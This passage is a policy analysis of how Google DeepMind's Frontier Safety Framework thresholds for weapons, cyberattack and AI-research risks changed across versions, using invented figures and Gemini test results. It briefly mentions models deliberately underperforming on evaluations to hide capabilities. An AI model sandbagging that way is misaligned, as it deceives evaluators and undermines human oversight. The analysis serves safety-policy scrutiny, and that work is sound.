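Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) replaced almost every part of the definition except the baseline. It lowered the threshold by adding medium-resourced actors and by requiring "uplift" instead of significant help with protocols. "Uplift" covers any kind of help, including planning, and the new wording has no adverb that sets a minimum amount.

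The reference scenarios work in the opposite direction, because a model's help counts only if it falls within a scenario that DeepMind has written down. Unless the list is complete, a model could give dangerous help in a case DeepMind overlooked, for example one involving an unusual agent or group, and still stay below the level.

The change in outcome is harder to judge. Version 2.0 was about what an actor becomes able to do. Expected harm also depends on how many people would try. Splitting the number of attacks into attempts and their chance of success shows the difference:

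additional expected harm = *a* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *d*

Here *a* is the number of attempts in a year, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances that an attempt succeeds without generative AI and with the model, and *d* is again the deaths per attack. Version 2.0 mainly concerned the gap between *p*₀ and *p*₁ for attacks with a large *d*. The level did not depend on *a*, so a model could reach it even if nobody wanted to carry out such an attack.

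In version 3.0, *a* matters as much as the other terms. If a violent movement spread and attempts doubled, the same model's additional expected harm would double, and it might reach the level with no change in its abilities. A low estimate of *a* could also keep a very capable model below the level. Intentions are harder to test than abilities, so the assessment now depends more on the judgement of DeepMind's threat modellers.

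Versions 2.0 and 3.0 can't be ranked by how high they set the bar either. Most of the edits point to a lower bar in version 3.0, but the test results for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that models won't reach the new level sooner than the old one.

### The tracked level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) kept the critical level unchanged and added a tracked level below it. Both levels use the same actors, scenarios and baseline, but the tracked level covers a material risk of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. This is the clearest lowering of the threshold in the domain's history, since it brings more models into scope and removes none. According to the GovAI review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this was the only version without a press release.

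A model that reaches only the tracked level needs no safety case and has no recommended security level. DeepMind's stated aim of informing governments about dangerous models applies only to models that reach critical levels.

The tracked level covers the same low to medium resourced actors, so a model that helps only a well-funded expert team is outside both levels.

### Three invented models

The following examples use made-up figures to illustrate the effect of all these edits. In these examples, each model changes the chance of success but not the number of attempts.

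- The pathogen model guides a layperson who is working with a known disease agent.
- The expert model is useless to laypeople but helps a team of PhD scientists develop a novel agent.
- The chemical model guides a layperson who is working with a chemical agent.

| Model | Attempts a year | Chance of success, before → after | Deaths per attack | Additional expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
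| Pathogen | 100 | 1 in 10,000 → 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Expert | 0.1 (one a decade) | 1 in 100 → 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 90 |
| Chemical | 100 | 1 in 1,000 → 1 in 100 | 10 | 9 |

Suppose that "severe" starts somewhere between 9 and 90 additional expected deaths a year, and that the reference scenarios include all three cases.

| Model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | amateur level | critical level | critical level | critical level |
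| Expert, well-funded team | expert level | none | none | none |
| Expert, modestly funded team | expert level | probably none | probably critical level | probably critical level |
| Chemical | none | none | none | tracked level |

DeepMind has worried about models like the pathogen model from the beginning, and every version places it at a critical level. That classification is less secure than the table suggests. If "severe" started at 100 expected deaths, the model would no longer reach the critical level in version 3.0. Version 2.0 would still include it, because an attack that kills 1,000 people is plainly a mass casualty event.

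The framework's coverage of a model that could help someone carry out a chemical attack killing ten people has only improved since 2024, when no level applied to it. Version 2.0 had a level for chemical weapons, but it concerned mass casualty events, and ten deaths is a low figure for one. Under version 3.0, the model's expected harm is too low to reach the level. The framework would not have required Google to do anything extra about such a model until April 2026, when the tracked level began to cover it.

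The expert model's classification changed in the opposite direction. It has reached no level since February 2025 because its user is a well-funded team. Its expected harm is the same as the pathogen model's, 90 deaths a year, and a single attack would be ten times as deadly. Under the acceptance rule in versions 3.0 and 3.1, DeepMind would treat it as an acceptable risk and add no weapons safeguards beyond the ordinary ones. That decision would depend on who benefits from the model, regardless of the number of deaths.

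### What happened to the expert threat

DeepMind did not explain in the definitions why it removed the expert level. This is odd, since it explained in a footnote to the same table that it dropped its autonomy level because another section covers most of the risk and the remaining misuse needs no heightened deployment safeguards. The expert level had presumably been used in practice, because Google DeepMind (2025) reported in its announcement of version 2.0 that it had already applied the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0, presumably with the 2024 levels.

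Version 3.0 restored part of the threat covered by the earlier expert level by including "medium resourced" actors. The current level sets no limit on expertise, so it can include a small group of trained scientists, and it no longer distinguishes between known and novel agents. Its expected-harm wording also gives weight to rare catastrophes, which the expert level was meant to address.

The upper limit of "medium" is unclear, but DeepMind's reasoning about theft gives a clue. It argues that the likely users are weaker hackers than "OC3 groups", the third of five grades on RAND's scale of attackers, which roughly means criminal syndicates and insiders. A state programme is well above this level. A university laboratory is harder to place because its staff may be excellent biologists but poor hackers.

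DeepMind did not restore accidents to the CBRN levels. Since version 2.0, it has defined misuse as threat actors using a model to cause harm, which excludes a well-meaning scientist who creates something dangerous with a model's help.

Dropping the expert level could delay safeguards if models become useful to experts before they become useful to amateurs. This could easily happen, because amateurs lack hands-on laboratory skill, which DeepMind itself considers hard to learn from text, while experts already have that skill and may be short of ideas, which a language model can supply. The change might matter little if a model good enough to help experts invent new agents would already be good enough to guide amateurs with old ones, since the remaining level would then trigger safeguards first.

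A safety case has to address each critical capability level that a model has reached. If a model has reached only the current weapons level, Google has to show that its safeguards stop actors with low to medium resources, but not that they stop a well-equipped expert. An expert's questions would look much more like ordinary research and would be harder for a filter to recognise.

Removing the expert level also helps DeepMind's case that level 2+ security is enough. If that level were still in place, state programmes, which are skilled at theft, would be among those with the most to gain, and the argument would be much weaker.

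Google's employees are another group of skilled people with access. In version 3.1, DeepMind wrote that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, already deal with the risk of insiders misusing a model at these levels, and that it needs no additional measures for now. The weapons safeguards apply only to external releases, so the baseline controls are the main protection while a model is still inside the company.

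### Evidence from the tests

Each wording requires a different kind of test. The amateur level of 2024 required comparing novices who use the model with novices who use something else, while the expert level required tests with experts. Version 2.0 referred to protocols, so it most closely matched the biology benchmarks that AI companies commonly use, which test knowledge of protocols through, for example, questions about failed virology experiments. Since version 3.0, a benchmark score has been only one input, and evaluators also have to estimate how much the model's help would matter in a full scenario, who would try it and how many people would die.

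The layout of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) fits this shift. Its weapons chapter starts with threat modelling, followed by about five pages on the assessment against the critical level and about one on the assessment against the tracked level. The "additional static evaluations", which are fixed sets of questions, come after these, so they seem to be supporting evidence and no longer the core of the case. The chapter then has a part on independent external testing.

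The chapter also has a part on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", the possibility that a model recognises a test and hides what it can do. The chapters on cyberattacks and manipulation have no separate part on this. The problem matters here because a model that underperforms on purpose would look safe however the level is worded.

Safeguards are tested separately. The Argon report describes one test of how well they cover CBRN requests and another of how well they resist jailbreaks. The jailbreak section has a heading for chemical and biological harm but none for radiological or nuclear harm, which suggests that DeepMind considers chemical and biological misuse more likely.

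Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the weapons alert threshold before version 3.0 of the framework, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed below it afterwards despite similar or better scores on virology troubleshooting and DNA cloning. This is still the most useful comparison for judging what a result would have meant under different wording.

This is surprising from the wording alone, because version 3.0 widened the group of actors and no longer required significant help, which should have made the level easier to reach. The most likely explanation is that the outcome clause made it harder to reach despite those changes. Strong answers about protocols counted heavily towards the level under version 2.0, but version 3.0 required them to result in severe expected harm. Google DeepMind concluded that they did not come close enough to that to set off an alert.

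Here is what Gemini 3 Pro's result would probably have meant under the other versions:

- Under version 2.0, it would probably have reached the alert threshold, since Deep Think did so with similar or lower scores on those two tests. DeepMind would then have had to assess how close the model was and draw up a response plan. Deep Think's final verdict suggests that the critical level itself would still have been out of reach, though perhaps not by much.
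- Under the amateur level of version 1.0, the verdict is uncertain. The outcome was less demanding than a mass casualty event, but DeepMind would have compared the model with "other means", which might have included other chatbots.
- Under the expert level of version 1.0, the benchmark scores would have counted for more, because troubleshooting virology and cloning DNA are tasks for trained people. Neither test involves inventing anything, so good scores would have been a reason to investigate and not proof that the model had reached the level.
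- Under version 3.1, the critical verdict would stay the same, but it would not settle the tracked level, which is lower and has no alert threshold of its own. A model could stay below the critical alert and still give enough help to create a material risk of smaller attacks.

The biggest uncertainty is therefore whether Gemini 3 Pro would significantly help a well-funded team of experts working on something new. DeepMind's verdict covers only low to medium resourced actors, although version 1.0 of the framework would have required DeepMind to assess help to experts too.

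Google often releases a series of upgrades to one model. According to their model cards, Gemini 3.7 Flash is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, 2026), which is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 2026). If each upgrade were compared only with the one before, a series could reach the weapons level through small gains without a full assessment. Version 3.1 guards against this by comparing a new model with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains add up. But the comparison uses general benchmarks, and the lighter weapons tests are optional at this stage, so an upgrade that improved mostly in biology could look minor.

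## Cyberattacks

Google DeepMind had two cyberattack levels in 2024 and now has one. In September 2025 it deleted the automated-attack level, which covered models that could attack poorly defended organisations without human help. It has kept the major-attack level, which covers models that help people carry out serious attacks, but has rewritten it twice. The table gives the key wording, with the company's words in quotation marks.

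| Part | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated-attack level | "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks" on organisations with "a limited security posture" | "drastically reduce the cost (e.g. through full automation)" of attacks on the same organisations | no level |
| Major-attack level | "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" | significant help with "high impact cyber attacks", cutting costs by "an order of magnitude or more" | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
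| Baseline for major attacks | none stated | "2024 AI technology and tooling" | no generative AI |

### Automating small attacks

Opportunistic attackers target whoever is easy to break into, such as a small firm that hasn't updated its software for years. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind noted that people with limited expertise could already carry out harmful attacks of this kind. It worried that automation would make these attacks much cheaper and let criminals launch them at scale.

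In version 2.0, Google DeepMind made full automation one example of how the cost of an attack might fall. This made it easier for a model to qualify if it does nearly all the work while a person approves each step. But the new wording also excluded some models that the old wording covered. Suppose a model can run an attack from start to finish but uses $3,000 of computing on a job that a criminal would do for $1,000. It would meet the 2024 wording because it fully automates the attack, but not the 2025 wording because it doesn't lower the cost.

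DeepMind also dropped the word "opportunistic", specified "end-to-end" attacks and gave examples of their results, such as deleting critical information or disabling key systems. A model that could only deface websites might have met the 2024 definition but would be unlikely to meet the 2025 one. Neither wording therefore sets a strictly higher bar. In practice the bar probably fell, because automated attacks that cost more than the criminals they replace aren't much of a threat.

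### From amateurs to a tenfold saving

The 2024 major-attack level focused on attacks by amateurs. DeepMind reasoned that severe attacks on important targets took a lot of expertise at every stage, and that a model with better programming and tool use could get an amateur past the difficult stages. Its example of a severe attack was disrupting critical national infrastructure.

In version 2.0, DeepMind stopped specifying who receives the help. Its rationale now mentioned "fairly well-resourced threat actors", who could carry out severe attacks more cheaply and therefore more often. Neither wording is strictly broader than the other. A tool that teaches beginners to be competent intruders but cuts professionals' costs by only a third fits only the 2024 wording, while a tool that makes a professional team ten times cheaper to run but that beginners can't use fits only the 2025 wording.

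DeepMind hasn't restored any limit on whom a model must help to reach the cyber level. A model that helped a state's hackers could therefore reach it, whereas the weapons level covers only help to actors with low to medium resources.

A tenfold saving on a whole attack is hard to achieve because a single stage that a model can't help with can prevent it. If an attack costs $1,000,000 and the model can't help with one stage that costs $150,000, perhaps recruiting someone inside the target company, the attack will still cost at least $150,000 even if everything else becomes free. The largest possible saving is then about 6.7-fold.

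The week version 2.0 appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety policies, worried that its thresholds were "substantially higher" than the old ones. He thought the weapons and cyber levels in particular looked rather high, although he expected safeguards to begin well below them. He also wanted to know what baseline DeepMind was comparing costs with, and presumed it was having no access to a general chatbot. If the baseline was the next best model on the market, he thought a tenfold cut was too high a threshold, because models could easily reach it in separate steps.

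In a footnote, DeepMind set the AI tools of 2024 as the baseline for the major-attack level. A fixed baseline counts improvements that build up over several models. For example, suppose an attack costs $500,000 with 2024 tools, and three successive models reduce that to $200,000, $100,000 and $40,000. No model is more than 2.5 times better than the one before, so none would reach a tenfold threshold measured against the latest tools. Compared with 2024 tools, the third model is 12.5 times better and reaches the level. The automated-attack level had no such footnote, so DeepMind never stated a baseline for "drastically".

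Mowshowitz's general worry was only partly right. The bar for automated attacks probably fell in version 2.0, and the weapons and major-attack levels can't be ranked against their predecessors. But a tenfold saving over attackers' existing tools was a demanding requirement. He was also right about the safeguards, since Google has kept cyber protections in place for models that reached only the alert threshold.

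### A weaker baseline

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind changed the baseline to a world without generative AI. For example, if an attack costs $1,000,000 without AI, $500,000 with 2024 tools and $80,000 with a new model, the $80,000 is compared with the $1,000,000.

| Baseline | Cost at the baseline | Cost with the new model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AI tools (version 2.0) | $500,000 | $80,000 | 6.25-fold |
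| No generative AI (version 3.0) | $1,000,000 | $80,000 | 12.5-fold |

If DeepMind had changed only the baseline, this model would have moved from below the level to above it. Under the old baseline, a model had to cut the cost to $50,000, but under the new one $100,000 would be enough. More generally, if 2024 tools made an attack *k* times cheaper, a tenfold saving on the old baseline equals a 10*k*-fold saving on the new one. The change of baseline therefore makes the level easier to reach whenever *k* is greater than 1, and makes no difference for attacks that 2024 tools didn't help with.

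However, DeepMind also replaced the tenfold requirement with expected harm in the same edit, so the 12.5-fold saving doesn't show whether the model reaches the current level.

### From savings to expected harm

To estimate the expected harm from a saving, someone has to estimate what attackers would do with the money. The simplest assumption is that they keep spending the same amount. Suppose that all the groups interested in this kind of attack together spend $10 million a year on it, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that each success does $50 million of damage.

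| Situation | Cost per attempt | Attempts a year | Successes a year | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | $1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | $50 million |
| 2024 AI tools | $500,000 | 20 | 2 | $100 million |
| New model | $80,000 | 125 | 12.5 | $625 million |

The model adds $575 million of expected damage a year compared with no AI, the current baseline, and would add $525 million compared with 2024 tools. The change of baseline doubled the saving but raises the additional harm by less than a tenth, because the saving is a ratio to the baseline and the additional harm is a difference from it. The baseline matters more for a model that produces a smaller saving. A model that reduced the cost of an attempt to $400,000 would allow 25 attempts and do $125 million of damage, which is $75 million more than with no AI but only $25 million more than with 2024 tools.

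The estimate's weak point is its assumption about spending. Criminals also need people to choose targets, negotiate ransoms and launder money, and cheaper break-ins don't supply those people. If the new model only doubled the number of attempts, from 10 to 20, the additional damage would be $50 million, less than a tenth of the first estimate. Defenders would also react. If better defences cut the success rate from one in ten to one in fifty, the 125 attempts would produce 2.5 successes and $75 million of additional damage. If the rate fell to one in 125, the model would cause no additional damage.

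DeepMind publishes no estimates of this kind. The move to expected harm also means the 2025 levels can't be ranked by how high their thresholds are, as two hypothetical attacks show.

| | Sabotaging a power grid | Ransomware against large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Saving compared with 2024 tools | 12-fold | 3-fold |
| Attempts a year, without AI → with the model | 0.1 → 0.2 | 200 → 600 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
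| Damage per success | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Additional expected damage a year | $10 million | $800 million |
| Version 2.0 | reached | not reached |
| Version 3.0, if severe starts at $100 million | not reached | reached |

The new wording fits the ransomware case better, because a threefold cut in the cost of a common crime could lead to enormous damage. The old wording was easier to check, because "an order of magnitude" was one of the few numbers in the misuse levels. An outsider with a decent estimate of attackers' costs could have used it to dispute DeepMind's verdict.

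Google DeepMind kept this definition in version 3.1 and didn't add a tracked level for cyberattacks, so the only threshold below the critical level is the alert threshold.

### What the Gemini tests measure

Although DeepMind removed the cost figure from the definition, it still estimates costs. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes a study of at least ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, worms (programs that spread between machines on their own) and state espionage. DeepMind divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to doing the damage. One or two experts per case estimated the cost of each phase, and DeepMind estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

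The tests are meant to show how large the saving would be with a particular model. DeepMind's "key skills" benchmark consists of 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They cover scouting, building attack tools, using existing ones and staying hidden. For Gemini 3 Pro, the evaluators concentrated on the 12 hardest, which they set at the level of an experienced professional. Each tests one difficult task, such as writing a program that exploits a known vulnerability.

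The model could run commands and scripts and search the web. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of solving a challenge within 10 attempts and a 92% chance within 50. Such generous scoring makes sense in a test that should err on the side of caution, though a real intruder usually can't fail 49 times without being noticed.

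Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 with shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended, but DeepMind's experts counted them after reading the transcripts and deciding that the model could probably have solved both properly. The score put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached.

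DeepMind still concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level. The main published evidence is that the model completed none of a newer set of 13 challenges, each of which simulates a full attack. The model might have to scout a network, exploit one weakness, explore further and then exploit another.

Failing all 13 is good evidence that the model couldn't run a sophisticated attack alone. It is weaker evidence about uplift, because a human attacker can take over where the model gets stuck. Suppose an attack has five stages that cost $200,000 each, and a model can do four of them almost for free. The model would score zero on an end-to-end test, yet it would cut the cost of the attack from $1 million to about $200,000. The definition concerns how much a model helps an attacker, but the deciding test measures automation, the subject of the level that DeepMind had deleted two months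 earlier. DeepMind's experts review all the results before reaching a verdict, so they may have allowed for this, but the report doesn't include an estimate of how much cheaper Gemini 3 Pro would make an attack.

Outside testers, whom DeepMind didn't name, found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). It did worse on hard tasks. DeepMind considered this consistent with its own results.

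Benchmarks that test separate cyber skills are quickly becoming less useful. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter, a company founder named Slater said that his firm's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human expertise. The firm sells continuous AI red teaming, which uses staged attacks to find weaknesses, and by the end of 2025 it had decided that the public benchmarks were "useless". Slater wants new tests to measure whether models can carry out longer attacks and how much effort or money those attacks take. DeepMind's 13 challenges address longer attacks, but DeepMind dropped the wording about the effort or money required.

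Google DeepMind reached the same verdict for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 3 Pro. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, it again assessed the model's cyberattack capabilities against the critical level. The report has separate parts on threat models, elicitation (getting the best performance out of a model) and independent external testing.

Google now gives some models with strong cyber abilities to selected defenders first. It did this with Gemini 4 Argon through its Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. For those users, the main protection against misuse is Google's choice of whom to trust. Google also gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders first. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*,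 and Google said it beat rival models on benchmarks about software vulnerabilities. Those benchmarks cover only one part of an attack, so the score can't show whether Carbon has reached the critical level.

### Was it right to delete the automated-attack level?

DeepMind gave no reason for the deletion in version 3.0, whose section on past changes lists only the dates of earlier versions. The nearest thing to an explanation is the update's general purpose. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, described the new definitions as separating "routine operational concerns from the most consequential threats". Attacks on small firms with poor security could well be a routine concern in this sense, but that is an inference.

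The best argument for the deletion is that defences adapt. DeepMind already used this argument in version 2.0 to explain why it didn't recommend stricter security for this level, saying that organisations might become better protected at about the time that models became good at attacking them. Google's recent models give the argument some support. According to Google, Argon found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. DeepMind also used agents built on Carbon to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the code library behind the Signal messaging app, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*.

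The size of the attacks matters too. Losing a week's work is serious for a dental practice, but it isn't a national emergency, and a framework for severe harm needs a minimum threshold. A level low enough to include such attacks would also cover a lot of ordinary security work, because a model that can find an unpatched server for a thief can also find it for the server's owner. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to weigh these benefits to defenders when they manage cyber risks.

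Some automated attacks may still be covered, because DeepMind's list of high-impact attacks includes worms, which can hit thousands of badly protected organisations without human help.

The argument from size is the weakest of these, because DeepMind's original worry was about scale. If a model attacks a million small organisations and has a 50% chance of success at each of the five steps in a break-in, it will break into about one in 32 of them, or 31,250. If each victim loses $20,000 and criminals without AI would have managed 2,500 of the break-ins, the additional damage is $575 million, the same as in the earlier example, where each attack did $50 million of damage. A success rate of one in 32 would discourage an attacker who wants to break into one particular bank, but an opportunist can move on to the next victim.

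These attacks would probably fall outside DeepMind's current wording, which covers only uplift with "high impact" attacks. Version 2.0 explained that phrase with examples such as disrupting organisations with strong security or causing large-scale effects on national infrastructure. DeepMind removed the explanation in version 3.0, so it could now count a wave of small attacks as high impact, but it is not required to.

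Defences also adapt unevenly. Large companies can put a new model to work on their own code within days. The deleted level covered organisations with poor security, many of which will install a fix late or never. Defenders' head start can also be short. Kovacs reported the release of Carbon to vetted defenders on 29 October 2026, and twelve days later reported that Google had opened it to paying developers and businesses. Even in early 2025, Mowshowitz was not persuaded by the argument about defences, and thought DeepMind should recommend at least security level 3 for a model that reached any critical level.

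If models learn to automate simple attacks well before they give serious help with major ones, the deletion delays the point at which the framework requires safeguards. DeepMind's reasoning suggests that models will develop in this order, since DeepMind said that people with limited expertise could already carry out simple attacks, while severe ones took significant expertise.

Test results also support this. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Apprentice-level skill is roughly what an opportunistic attack needs. The tasks are exercises, not break-ins at real firms, so the figure doesn't show that a model could have reached the deleted level. But the success rate rose steeply, and models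 have improved since.

OpenAI has since reported that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI sets its own levels, so this doesn't establish whether Astra meets any of DeepMind's. Still, a model that might be critical by OpenAI's standard would be a strong candidate for a level that required only drastically cheaper attacks on badly protected organisations.

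DeepMind's published tests can't show whether Gemini would have reached the deleted level. The evaluators focused on challenges for experienced professionals and retired their other cyber evaluations, which they said added little to the key skills benchmark. That was reasonable for judging major attacks. An easier test would be more informative about the deleted level. It would give the model a fixed budget to attack many ordinary networks with old software and weak passwords, and count how many it gets into.

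A tracked level would suit cheap, automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, and would require DeepMind to assess the remaining risk without a full safety case. DeepMind says it may add tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops. For now, the framework treats the cyber risk as acceptable if a model can carry out such attacks but gives too little help with major ones.

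## Automation and acceleration of AI research

A model that speeds up AI research is dangerous indirectly, because every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner and leave people less time to prepare. Google DeepMind has had two levels for this risk since 2024. The acceleration level covers models that make AI research much faster, and the automation level covers models that can do the research without people. DeepMind rewrote both levels in version 2.0 and again in version 3.0, then kept the wording in version 3.1.

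| Part | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration: ability or record | "could", "if deployed widely" | "can or has been used" | "has been used" |
| Acceleration: what speeds up | research at a leading lab, or comparably at other groups | "AI progress" | "AI progress" |
| Acceleration: how much | for example, algorithmic progress "by 3X" | "substantially", for example "2x" | "substantially" |
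| Acceleration: compared with | none stated | "2020-2024 rates" | "historical rates" |
| Automation: which work | the whole "AI R&D pipeline" | the whole "AI R&D pipeline" | "the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities |
| Automation: at what cost | "a fraction of human labor costs" | competitive with people who use AI tools | "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |

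### Three times and two times

Version 2.0 changed the example for the acceleration level from a threefold speed-up to a twofold one, but this does not necessarily mean that DeepMind lowered the level, because the two figures measure different things. The threefold figure was for algorithmic progress, which means finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. The twofold figure was for AI progress as a whole, much of which comes from using more computing power.

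Suppose algorithms supply a share *a* of total progress and growth in computing power supplies the rest. If a model makes algorithmic progress *k* times faster and doesn't affect the growth in computing power, the new pace of total progress, as a multiple of the old one, is

(1 − *a*) + *a* × *k* = 1 + *a*(*k* − 1)

With *k* = 3 and *a* = 1/2, this comes to 2, so the 2024 and 2025 figures are equivalent if algorithms account for exactly half of all progress.

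Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published estimates around 2024 that imply a slightly lower share. The computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. These gains multiply, so their shares are calculated with logarithms. With fourfold growth in computing power, the combined gain is twelvefold a year and *a* is log 3 / log 12, or about 0.44. With fivefold growth, *a* is about 0.41. The share may well be different in 2026, but these are the right years for judging version 2.0, whose baseline was 2020 to 2024.

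A direct calculation gives the same answer. If algorithmic progress runs three times as fast, the yearly threefold gain becomes 3 × 3 × 3, or 27-fold. With fourfold growth in computing power, the total gain is 108-fold a year instead of twelvefold, so overall progress is about 1.88 times as fast (log 108 / log 12).

| Share of progress from algorithms (*a*) | Total speed-up if algorithmic progress triples | Algorithmic speed-up needed to double total progress |
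|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.41 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.44 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Using Epoch's numbers, the twofold figure was slightly more demanding than the threefold one, but a small error in the estimate of *a* could erase the difference. Improvements that need little computing power, such as better ways of letting a model use tools, would raise *a*. A model that also helped design chips or build data centres would speed up the part of progress that the formula holds fixed. DeepMind offered both figures only as examples, so the amount of speed-up seems to have stayed about the same in version 2.0.

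Version 3.0 gives no figure, which matters more. If a model makes algorithmic progress 1.7 times faster and *a* is 0.44, total progress is about 1.3 times faster. Some people would call that substantial, since a year's work would take about nine months. Others would say it is within the range of a good year. Version 2.0 set the figure at 2, so an outsider who accepted the estimate could have argued that 1.3 was well below it.

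DeepMind has also never chosen a unit for the pace of AI progress. Effective compute, which combines algorithmic progress with computing power, would have worked, but DeepMind used it only to schedule tests in Version 1.0. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute because they flatten as they approach 100%, even when models are improving as fast as before.

### From "could" to "has been used"

The change of verb probably delays safeguards more than the missing number does. In 2024 a model reached the level if it *could* speed up research, but under the current wording it reaches the level once people have used it to do so and AI progress has sped up as a result.

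A hypothetical model finishes training in January, and tests suggest that it would double the pace of AI progress if every research team used it. Google gives it to its researchers in March, and by June they are working at the faster pace. By December the company has enough results to see a clear break from earlier years. Under version 1.0 or 2.0, the model reaches the level in January. Under version 3.0 or 3.1, it reaches the level in June at the earliest, and nobody can show that it has until December. From June to December, the researchers make as much progress as they would have made in a year at the old pace.

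The comparison test shows that this part of the definition became stricter. Every model that "has been used" to speed up research also meets the older wording, "can or has been used", but some models meet only the older wording because nobody has used them yet. The word "has" in version 2.0 added little, except to cover a model whose tests had underestimated it.

A track record is preferable because the effect of a model on the pace of research depends on the habits of hundreds of people. A benchmark of short research tasks is weak evidence that a model could double that pace. Actual use is better evidence than any test, and Google is well placed to observe it. A forecast could also be wrong in either direction. For example, a model with impressive scores might save researchers very little time, and Google would have written an unnecessary safety case.

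But a record of past use is a poor basis for a review that is meant to happen in advance. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached one of the research levels, and its examples of such use include automating AI research. A new model can hardly reach the acceleration level without first being used heavily inside the company, so, taken literally, the policy calls for the review after the event it is meant to guard against.

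DeepMind can avoid this by acting on the alert threshold. In version 3.0, it also committed to determining whether a model "has met or will meet" a level, so a confident forecast would have been enough. The acceptance rules in version 3.1 refer only to levels that a model has reached. Avoiding the problem then depends on the margin between the alert threshold and the level, which DeepMind has not published.

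Another reason to doubt that the level fits a single model is that DeepMind expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows". It argues that stolen weights would therefore be less useful alone, which counts against security stricter than level 3. The argument is sensible, but it makes it harder to say which model has reached the level. If five successive models each raise the pace of research by 15%, together they double it (1.15⁵ is about 2.0), but none of them does so alone. The most cautious approach would be to treat the model in use when the combined speedup reaches the threshold, and its successors, as having reached the level.

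### A baseline without a date

Version 2.0 used the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024 as its baseline. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer instead to "historical rates", which could mean the rates in those same years, in all the years before AI tools became useful, or in the recent past. If it means the recent past, the baseline rises as progress speeds up.

In the next table, the pace of AI progress is 100 in every year up to 2024 and then rises by 20% a year. The last column compares each year's pace with the average of the previous five years.

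| Year | Pace | Compared with 2020–2024 | Compared with the previous five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 120 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2026 | 144 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2027 | 173 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 207 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 2030 | 299 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The rate of progress reaches twice the fixed window's rate in 2028, but its ratio to the moving window's rate levels off at about 1.7, however long the acceleration lasts. By 2030, AI would be advancing three times as fast as in the early 2020s, yet someone using the moving window and a twofold threshold would still report that the level had not been reached.

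DeepMind may not intend a moving window, and a careful evaluator would not use one. Dropping the dates also has some merit, since the 2020–2024 window would look arbitrary in a document meant to last. But DeepMind could have fixed the baseline without a date by writing "the years before AI contributed materially to AI research."

Both versions also compare the present with the past, whereas version 1.0 is easier to read as comparing a lab that has the model with the same lab without it. These comparisons can give different results. If useful ideas become twice as hard to find while AI makes researchers twice as productive, progress continues at its old pace, so a comparison with the past shows no acceleration even though the lab would slow to half speed without the model. Conversely, a company that doubles its spending on chips will speed up even if its AI tools are useless. The words "resulting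 in" should exclude that case, but someone then has to work out how much of the speed-up came from the chips.

The wordings give different answers for models like these:

| Model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and unused, but would double total progress if deployed | reached | reached | not yet |
| In use and doubling researchers' output, while ideas become twice as hard to find | probably reached | not reached | not reached |
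| Triples the speed of a small outside lab but adds little at the frontier | reached | unclear | unclear |

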